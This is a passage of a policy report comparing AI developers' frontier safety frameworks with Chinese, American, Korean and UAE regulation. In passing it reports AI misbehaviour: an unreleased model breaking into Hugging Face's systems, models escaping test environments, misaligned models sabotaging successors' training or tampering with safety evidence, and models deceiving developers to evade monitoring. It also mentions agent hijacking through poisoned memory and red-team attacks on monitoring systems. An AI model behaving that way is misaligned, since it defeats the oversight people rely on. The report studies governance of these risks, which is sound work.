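NAVER's rewrite leaves its framework with four elements, or five counting the implied halt. The US frameworks have changed too. Anthropic's current policy no longer has the detailed elicitation clause that METR counted, and it now promises to delay in only two situations. Google DeepMind's framework used to require reassessing a model whenever it gained meaningful new abilities. Version 3.1 requires this only if the new abilities could also undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

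METR's count shows whether a provision exists, and one sentence can be enough. NVIDIA gets credit for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying when a pause would be necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a much stricter standard, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median framework scored 18%. Even a framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach only 54%, so much of what is missing from NAVER's or G42's framework is also missing from the American ones.

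### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score badly on a test of weapons knowledge by refusing questions it could answer. Someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away would then have a more capable model than the testers saw. Elicitation is meant to measure what that person could get the model to do. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, train it further on the task, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

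Six US developers had such a clause in METR's survey. OpenAI tests with a negligible refusal rate, the highest settings and the best scaffolding available. Microsoft matches its effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations", but the passage METR quotes doesn't list any techniques. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers, except in AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that than it does, so it also treats its own rate of progress as evidence.

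G42 is more specific than Amazon about elicitation. It names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, and wants testers to overcome refusals. The order of its tests is a weakness, because elicitation seems to belong to the in-depth evaluations, which G42 runs only if simple benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability. A model that refused many benchmark questions could seem to lack the ability and never reach the in-depth stage.

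Neither of NAVER's texts has an elicitation clause. Anthropic's old policy required at least basic fine-tuning and tests of models without safety training, but the company now promises only "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. The Future of Life Institute still praised Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in July 2026, so the company seems to have continued the practice after dropping the requirement.

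### Risks before release

A company's own staff use a model before any customer does, and often give it more access. Anthropic thinks sabotage by misaligned AI is most likely to become possible first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with evidence about their safety. OpenAI tightened sandboxing (the isolation of test environments), network access and permissions across its research systems after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

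Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have provisions on internal use:

- Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also look back at decisions to start using such models between reports.
- OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to agents that only its staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems.
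- Google DeepMind requires approval for "high-risk internal deployments" of models that have reached its levels for AI research or for stealth.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use rather than after, so the clause may not yet prevent such use from starting before the evaluation.

G42 evaluates models throughout their life, but its deployment levels apply to products for outside customers, and its security levels address theft. Neither covers a model that damages G42's own network. NAVER's reviews follow a service from planning until after launch, so they wouldn't cover a research agent that never became a service. TC260 describes this risk through examples of models that escaped test environments, but those examples don't commit any developer to check for it.

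### Written arguments that a model is safe

Under Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage, a developer could base its safety case, or argument that the model is safe, on evidence that, for example, the model isn't capable of undetected sabotage, monitoring and code review would catch sabotage, or the model shows no tendency to deceive. At first, evidence of the model's limited ability may be enough. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the safety case, Anthropic wants the analysis to account for the possibility that those systems have manipulated the evidence.

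Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its critical thresholds, and its governance function reviews any material update to the case after release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, which the company's Safety Advisory Group uses to assess the remaining risk. Microsoft staff must argue to executives that a model's risk is no higher than medium and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports with its new framework and published one for its Muse Spark model.

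G42 promises to document design decisions, risk assessments and safety measures, and NAVER carries out an impact assessment before launching a high-risk service. Someone could build a safety case from these records, but neither NAVER's text nor the published summary of G42's framework requires anyone to explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

### Outside testers

None of the three US clauses on outside testing guarantees an outside test before every release. OpenAI's depends on whether the company thinks a deployment warrants one. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and Anthropic includes outside evaluations in its Risk Reports "as appropriate".

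The difference is clearer in practice. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. G42 is not among those partners, although METR helped with its framework. In 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's analyses of sabotage and automated research. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This scrutiny is valuable, but it covers the company's reasoning and defences and does not replace testing each new model before customers get it.

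G42's yearly external review isn't tied to any release. Independent experts may advise NAVER before a launch, but the company doesn't promise to let them test anything.

### Staff who raise concerns

An employee may be the first person to notice that a company has skipped a test. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. It also won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. OpenAI promises to track and investigate concerns, while xAI protects employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. NVIDIA interviews its engineers about early warning signs, which may reveal problems that nobody wanted to report formally.

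Google DeepMind's governance section has no such clause. Even a written policy may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

G42's Governance Board investigates reports of possible non-compliance, so the company must have some way to receive them. The passages METR quotes don't specify whether employees can report anonymously or how they are protected. NAVER's reporting channels are for users.

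### Clauses about competitors

Only US developers have clauses that relax their obligations because of what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have them, and Amazon may have a less obvious one. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks count only the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". If a competitor's public model counts as an existing tool, the release of that model could put Amazon's model back below the threshold without any change to the framework.

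If Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by pointing to the risk from other companies, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Conversely, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

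Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for it for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

Neither NAVER's framework nor G42's halt clause has such an exception, so here a missing provision makes a framework stricter.

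### What NAVER and TC260 add

NAVER and TC260 go further than most US developers in addressing what happens after a model becomes part of a product. G42 mostly follows the US pattern, so these provisions are not typical of non-Western companies.

NAVER explicitly includes risks that come from how models are combined. Each model in a NAVER service could pass its own tests and the combination could still fail, for example if one model summarises a customer's symptoms wrongly and another gives sound advice for the wrong illness. NVIDIA comes closest among the US developers, since its risk categories depend partly on the intended use and the level of autonomy.

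TC260 divides responsibility among more groups than US frameworks do. Its version 3.0 has separate guidance for model developers, for those who build and deploy applications, for those who operate them and for users. The guidance for users is longer than the guidance for developers. US frameworks mainly bind the company that publishes them, though Microsoft gives customers documentation on prohibited uses. The Canadian developer Cohere publishes security guides for businesses.

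On AI agents, US developers mostly consider how much a capable agent could do. TC260 also considers how an attacker might take one over by stealing its credentials, diverting it from its goal, tampering with a tool it calls or planting false information in its memory. An appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine of the document's 48 Chinese-language pages. NAVER is introducing agents too, but so far promises only to examine the new risks they bring.

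TC260's section on robots covers deceived sensors, physical injury and failures that spread through a group, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or drones. None of the US threat models in METR's survey deals with robots as products. Anthropic mentions robotics, but as a field where automated research could move dangerously fast.

Both sides address supply-chain security, but to different degrees. TC260 covers flaws in chips, computing networks, software libraries and agent plug-ins that could let attackers in. Google DeepMind's possible security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, and Anthropic recommends central controls on third-party applications and software updates. These two US provisions mainly protect the developer's own models, whereas TC260 addresses the whole industry.

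Emergency response provisions appear on both sides. TC260 calls for a national system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. G42's board must write an incident response plan, and the company shares threat intelligence with industry partners. In the US, Amazon has incident protocols, and xAI describes how it may cut off users, temporarily shut down a system and study what went wrong. Anthropic's previous policy required exercises for emergencies such as a security breach or a sudden need to pause training, but the current policy no longer includes that commitment.

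### What a missing provision can mean

Some provisions matter less to a developer that works behind the frontier or builds on other companies' models. If NAVER can access an outside model only through the supplier's servers, it may be unable to remove the model's refusals and test its full ability, which the supplier is better placed to do. METR has written a separate example framework for "Pre-Frontier AI", which suggests that it doesn't expect every developer to use the same text. But NAVER also trains its own models, so this explains only part of the gap.

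A provision missing from a framework can also be in another document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no rules for ordinary users but refers to the company's Usage Policy, which sets them. Comparing TC260's framework with the Responsible Scaling Policy alone could therefore make TC260's look far more demanding.

Other companies follow safety practices without publicly committing to them. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai has arrangements for incidents and for models used internally. These may protect people as well as a written commitment would, but Z.ai could abandon them without outsiders noticing.

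Sometimes the provision probably doesn't exist. Z.ai returned the institute's survey, which asks 16 questions about whistleblowing, and the institute still found no clear channel for Z.ai employees to raise concerns. It reached the same conclusion about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but neither company returned the survey, so either might have an internal channel it hasn't made public.

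## Do state rules supply what company policies lack?

Google DeepMind's framework has no clause protecting employees who report safety problems. California law now fills part of that gap by requiring large AI developers to give staff who manage severe risks an anonymous way to report them inside the company. This requirement is a functional equivalent, meaning a rule in another kind of document that serves the same purpose as a missing framework provision. If Chinese law contained enough functional equivalents, the lack of company frameworks in China would matter much less.

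A state rule is the functional equivalent of a company commitment only if it binds the developer, covers the same severe risk, applies before the harm occurs and is enforced. A law that bars chatbots from insulting users could bind developers, apply before harm occurs and be enforced, but it wouldn't address the risk of a model helping a beginner grow a pathogen.

### Filing a model in China

China's most important binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public. According to the China Media Project, a research group, a company can legally launch a model only after filing it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and meeting the regulator's standards.

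The main standard behind the filing, GB/T 45654, took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is voluntary on its own, but it gains force because regulators use it when they handle filings.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two are inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The list does not name weapons design, hacking or loss of control. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health,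 but the standard does not require testers to ask for them.

Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, a minimum of 1,130 in total. A developer could use some of the remaining 870 to test knowledge of weapons. Even then, the pass mark would be a poor safeguard, because only 90% of the sampled answers have to be free of the listed risks. If 40 of 2,000 questions were about pathogens and the model gave dangerous help with all of them, it could still score 98%. The test measures how often a model gives a bad answer, while the capability thresholds in American frameworks concern the worst thing it could help someone do.

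Some other requirements are closer to those in a company framework. Developers must check models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor inputs for attacks, and repeat their internal safety assessment after important updates. They must also train and run models in separate environments. These measures could make a model harder to tamper with, whatever the regulator's main reason for requiring them.

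CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. The content rules, however, seem to work. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek only praised government policy. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but added government-sponsored ones. The researchers reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so the restriction was probably in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website. The sample is small, but it suggests that Chinese rules can change how a model behaves even outside China.

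However, the filing rule has two large exceptions. Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including one from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek, write in *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Z.ai would therefore apparently not have needed a filing just to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, though it would need one for a public chatbot built on the model. The *Science* article suggests more caution about open-sourcing frontier models, because people could misuse them to cause extreme harm.

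### China's other layers

China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025. The law is binding, but the new article mostly describes what the state will do, such as supporting research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers.

The ethics review measures of April 2026 are more demanding. They are binding and require review before a project starts, so they meet two of the four conditions. Whether they meet the second condition depends on what reviewers count as an ethical problem. CAICT, one of the two institutes planning the supporting standards, has signalled that it may set up its own review centre, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company that outsourced its review could then have a state institute judging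 its projects.

TC260 issued practice guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025. They cover three types of incident: harmful content, data security failures such as leaks or poisoned training data, and cyberattacks, which include tampering with a model. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China describes the four tiers:

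| Tier | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | – |
| 4 | General | – |

The guidelines call for response teams, drills, automated alerts and, where necessary, suspension of the service. Companies are also expected to notify regulators of significant incidents. Practice guidelines are not law, although China's general cybersecurity rules may separately require companies to report a leak or an attack.

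The rules cover few severe risks. They mention a model sharing hacking techniques, but not weapons or loss of control. If an agent escaped its test environment without harming anyone, the business loss and social harm would be close to zero, so the incident would probably rank low or not at all. A frontier developer would want to treat the same escape as an urgent warning.

A single AI law could combine these layers, but it doesn't seem close. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University published the third expert proposal for one. The same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were not yet right for unified legislation and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

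### How a voluntary text becomes a yardstick

Unlike the filing rule, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has no legal force of its own. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in an interview with Chinese state television why companies might follow it anyway (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). He compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, and he expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers.

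A framework that regulators can judge companies against works best alongside a binding but general rule. Suppose an AI agent leaks customers' medical records, and a regulator has to decide whether its developer took adequate precautions. The law may not specify what precautions an agent needs, but TC260's framework discusses stolen credentials and poisoned memory, so the regulator can ask what the developer did about each. A developer that expects these questions has good reason to prepare its answers.

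Voluntary texts can also become firmer. The national standard on generative AI, released in April 2025, is based on a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. Parts of the new framework could become national standards too, and TC260 has already released a draft of one on grading risks.

But a regulator can choose which parts of the framework to check. The framework covers far more risks than the filing standard does, and officials who care mainly about political content could apply it strictly on that subject and ignore the passages on weapons. It also sets no test score at which a model becomes too dangerous, so a developer and a regulator could interpret the same passage very differently. For severe risks, the framework fails the first and fourth conditions until a regulator uses it against a company.

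### California and New York

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill's text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

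Each of them must publish and follow a framework that deals with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI adopted nearly the same figures in its second framework.

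The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

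New York's RAISE Act is very similar. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the two laws. The New York entries come from the State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
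|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Description in the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
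| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | – | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws prohibit a large developer from violating its own framework, so a state attorney general can enforce the promises in it. This applies only to the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law. Breaking a promise in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

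The laws leave the hardest choices to the developer. A company has to define thresholds and explain how it assesses them, but neither state sets the level of danger or prescribes a test. A developer could comply with a high threshold and a weak evaluation, as long as it described them accurately and did what it had promised. The penalties may even discourage ambitious commitments, because a company could be fined for breaking them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, though an investigation could do far more harm to its reputation.

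Incident reporting has a narrower gap. Both laws count theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers may have to report such deception before anyone is hurt, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have no duty under these laws to report the theft of its most dangerous model if nobody has yet been hurt, although New York will soon require developers to report most other critical incidents to officials within days.

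Whistleblower protection comes much closer to a full equivalent. California bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation with reasonable cause. Large developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the anonymous reporting channel. These rules meet all four conditions for the staff they cover, but Google DeepMind's employees in London may not have the same protection.

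Neither law limits its definition of a developer to American companies. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, and publishing weights for others to use would seem to count as deployment. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold. If it trained a Qwen model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it in New York, it would apparently have to publish a framework, which it has not done so far. The same requirement would apply to G42 or NAVER if they met the revenue and compute conditions, though New York might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with few assets there.

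### Federal reviews and the White House accord

Federal policy could weaken these state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Such an order does not repeal a state law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a later White House proposal that would override state AI laws, but it was still a proposal in July 2026. California's law includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

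Federal measures so far are mostly voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 that created a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. Security agencies lead the process with CAISI, the government's testing centre. A classified benchmark determines whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages developers of such models to provide up to 30 days' access before release. This testing could serve the same function as a company's own cyber evaluations, but developers can decline to take part.

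In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews. The government kept the framework's text private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI and its partners asked the president to release it. There is good reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret, since it could reveal what the government's own hackers can do. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the review is stricter than the companies' own tests.

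Federal testing already fills one gap in Anthropic's framework. The company's policy has no threshold for nuclear weapons, but since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have assessed its models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. These assessments test for dangerous capabilities and are run by people with the necessary clearance, but they don't meet the first condition because Anthropic takes part by choice.

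The US government can also restrict a particular model using powers created for other purposes. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because of fears that foreign adversaries could jailbreak it. That order was binding, unlike the reviews, but companies cannot know in advance what result would lead to such an order.

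SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic went further on September 29, 2026, when they signed an accord with the president. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frontier safety frameworks, did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work to prevent their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

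The accord at first had no dates. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on several:

- By December 31, 2026, each company must have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and must hire an external auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.
- Also by the end of the year, the companies are to publish a roadmap for technical safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports this deadline.
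- By the end of January 2027, they are to set minimum standards for internal safety controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also mentions a January date for board reviews.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that it sets no penalties for missed deadlines. State law could give the accord a little more force. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could be penalized for falsely claiming that its auditor had approved its safeguards, even though the audit was voluntary.

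### South Korea and the UAE

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also known as the AI Framework Act, sets one group of duties for high-impact uses of AI in areas such as health care and another for systems trained with compute above a threshold. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California and New York, and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people.

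Lee reports that NAVER rewrote its framework partly because of the act, but NAVER adopted only the part of the act about use. It dropped its own compute trigger in the same year the state introduced one. If NAVER trained a model above the threshold, Korean law would require some of the risk management that NAVER no longer promises in its framework. The law might therefore be functionally equivalent to those promises for NAVER's largest future models, but not for smaller ones.

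The Korean duties are binding and apply before harm occurs, but they are less specific than California's about which severe risks they cover. Enforcement is also weak for now. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

The UAE regulates AI more lightly. It has data-protection and cybercrime laws, and in 2024 it issued a charter of principles for developing and using AI. None of these appears to require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, obtain approval for a frontier model or publish a safety framework. G42's framework is therefore probably the main source of its duties on severe risks, and G42 can change it. An important outside constraint comes from the US Commerce Department, which made its November 2025 approval of advanced chip exports to G42 conditional on security and reporting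 requirements. Those conditions may help protect model weights on the chips, but they are meant to control American technology and do not replace tests of what G42's models can do.

### Four missing provisions

The next table applies the four conditions to provisions that are missing or weak in company policies. For incident reporting, "before the harm" means early enough to prevent a worse incident.

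| Missing provision | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Fails on risk. Tests for the filing are compulsory in practice, but they concern content and service quality | Partial. State law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they choose the tests |
| Incident reporting | Partial. Guidelines cover leaks, tampering and attacks, but lack the force of law and omit most severe risks | Partial. State law is binding, but most duties begin only after death or injury |
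| Release approval | Fails on risk. Officials can block a public service, but not for failing a test of weapons knowledge that the standard does not include | Fails on legal force. Developers can decline the federal review, and no state approves releases |
| Publication | Fails on risk. Services must disclose their uses and limitations, with no duty to publish results on severe risks | Passes for large developers, which must publish a framework and summaries of results |

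The sharpest contrast is in the row on release approval. China requires approval before release and American policy does not, but China's published criteria mostly concern other dangers. New York does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. However, the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could file a complete one even if its model had failed every safety test.

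The Chinese guidelines define incidents more broadly than the American laws in one respect, since they count tampering with a model as an incident even if nobody is injured. Combining this definition with New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would be better than either system alone.

California's advantage on publication is new and partly builds on what companies were already doing. The legislature noted that major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks as an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. SB 53 made the practice compulsory. Chinese lawmakers have no comparable set of company frameworks to build on.

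### Is China's legal baseline stronger?

Regulation arguably gives Chinese companies a stronger baseline than their missing frameworks suggest. DeepSeek must complete the required filing for a public chatbot even if a competitor skips it, whereas several American frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to competitors. Chinese companies also face compulsory ethics reviews and rules on personal data. These rules may matter more to an ordinary user worried about privacy or discrimination than a promise about novel pathogens.

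The case is much weaker for severe risks. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese authorities remained focused mainly on information security and content. Contacts close to the regulators described "safety" in practice as security and control of information. Weapons misuse received comparatively little attention. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

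These reports come from conversations at a conference, not a survey of every laboratory. Several of the people involved argued that American limits on chip exports undermine safety by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power for tests. This is plausible, but they also had an interest in seeing the limits lifted. Still, the account of regulators' priorities fits the published standard well. The China Media Project notes that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the AIIA commitments had contributed to that standard, so the standard probably reflects what those companies understood officials to mean by safety.

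If laboratories treat safety as compliance, gaps in the rules matter more. A developer that tests for what the filing requires will test thoroughly for separatism but may never test for weapons uplift. American developers can treat safety as compliance too, and SB 53 lets them set their own thresholds. But they must publish those thresholds, so outsiders can object to weak ones.

China could close part of the gap through its existing system. TC260 could add weapons and cyber questions to the standard and replace the 90% pass mark with a separate limit for the most dangerous answers, and regulators could enforce both changes through the filing process. China would also need people who can judge the results. Asia Society finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, although several ministries and technical institutes have part of the expertise. The US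 has a similar problem, because CAISI knows how to test models but cannot stop a release.

Even a stricter filing standard would not cover a model that a Chinese company used only for its own research or published as weights. California goes further on internal use, requiring large developers to manage its risks and send the state summaries of their assessments. Those summaries are confidential, and companies do not need state approval before their staff start using a model.

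## How do translation and access affect the comparison?

In China, a company that wants to offer a public chatbot must satisfy the regulator's standards as part of a procedure called *bei'an* (备案), translated as "filing". The Chinese term can mean just handing in a form for the record, as the English word suggests, but in practice this procedure is closer to a licence. Someone who relied on the translation might conclude that China has no approval step before release.

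### Seven Chinese terms

The table lists seven terms that can change how a reader classifies a provision. The phrases for *hongxian* and *bei'an* are invented examples, and the others come from version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

| Term | Range of meaning | Phrase | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *anquan* (安全) | Safety, security | 确保安全 | Prevent accidents | Keep out attackers or banned content |
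| *shikong* (失控) | Malfunction, loss of human control | 防范失控 | Prevent machines from malfunctioning | Prevent AI from escaping human control |
| *kekong* (可控) | Controllable, manageable | 风险可控 | The risk is manageable | People can control the AI system |
| *hongxian* (红线) | Red line, a limit nobody may cross | 模型越过红线 | The model did something forbidden | The model reached an intolerable level of risk |
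| *dixian* (底线) | Bottom line, a minimum to uphold | 筑牢安全底线 | Strengthen basic protections | Fix a point at which work must stop |
| *fenji* (分级) | Grading, sorting into levels | 风险分级 | Sort risks by severity | Rate how well a developer handles risks |
| *bei'an* (备案) | Filing, registration | 模型已备案 | The company notified the regulator | The regulator cleared the model |

*Anquan* is the hardest term to translate because it can mean either safety or security. In one sentence of version 3.0, TC260 uses it first for a safety baseline and then for national security. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) contrasts AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan*, which in English would be AI safety, cybersecurity and data security. Sheehan and Singer add that the word can refer to the control of politically sensitive content. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that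 people sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably in English too.

Translation affects even the titles of documents. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its framework, but the law firm Haynes Boone titled its summary *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, so a search for "AI safety" would not find it. The official English title of the generative AI standard GB/T 45654 contains "security", but CSET chose "safety" because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. That choice is reasonable, but it could lead English readers to expect tests for weapons knowledge in a standard that mostly covers content.

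*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found no established Chinese definition of *shikong* ("loss of control") in the context of AI. The glossary distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or intentions and people losing the ability to manage it. TC260 uses the word for both, and also for a single malfunctioning warehouse robot. In version 2.0, TC260 even wrote of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which an American framework would call misuse.

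A keyword search can therefore find the wrong passage. In the list of risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the English phrase "loss of control" appears once, in a passage on failures in systems such as self-driving cars. A search for that phrase would miss the scenario in which AI tries to seize control from humans, which has the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

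The translation of *kekong* as "controllable" can also mislead. ChinAI reports that CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated one as "controllable risk", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. "Controllable" is apparently the lowest of the four grades, but an English reader could easily place it above "low".

*Dixian* ("bottom line") is harder to define. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) connects bottom-line thinking about AI with safety thresholds and worst cases, so the term can involve a threshold. But when TC260 calls for a strong *dixian* in version 3.0, it refers to laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Translating *dixian* as "red line" there would make the framework seem to contain a halt condition like the Shanghai framework's.

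*Hongxian* ("red line") has more than one use. In the Shanghai framework, it means a level of risk. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes an international statement from scientists meeting in Beijing whose red lines are kinds of behaviour, including autonomous replication and deceiving regulators.

### Duty or advice?

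Chinese national standards use 应 (*ying*, "shall") for requirements and 宜 (*yi*, "should") for recommendations, and CSET's translation preserves the distinction. Under GB/T 45654, the rules for labeling safety data "shall" focus on the main safety risks and "should" cover all 31. A translation that used "must" for both would make covering all 31 look like a requirement.

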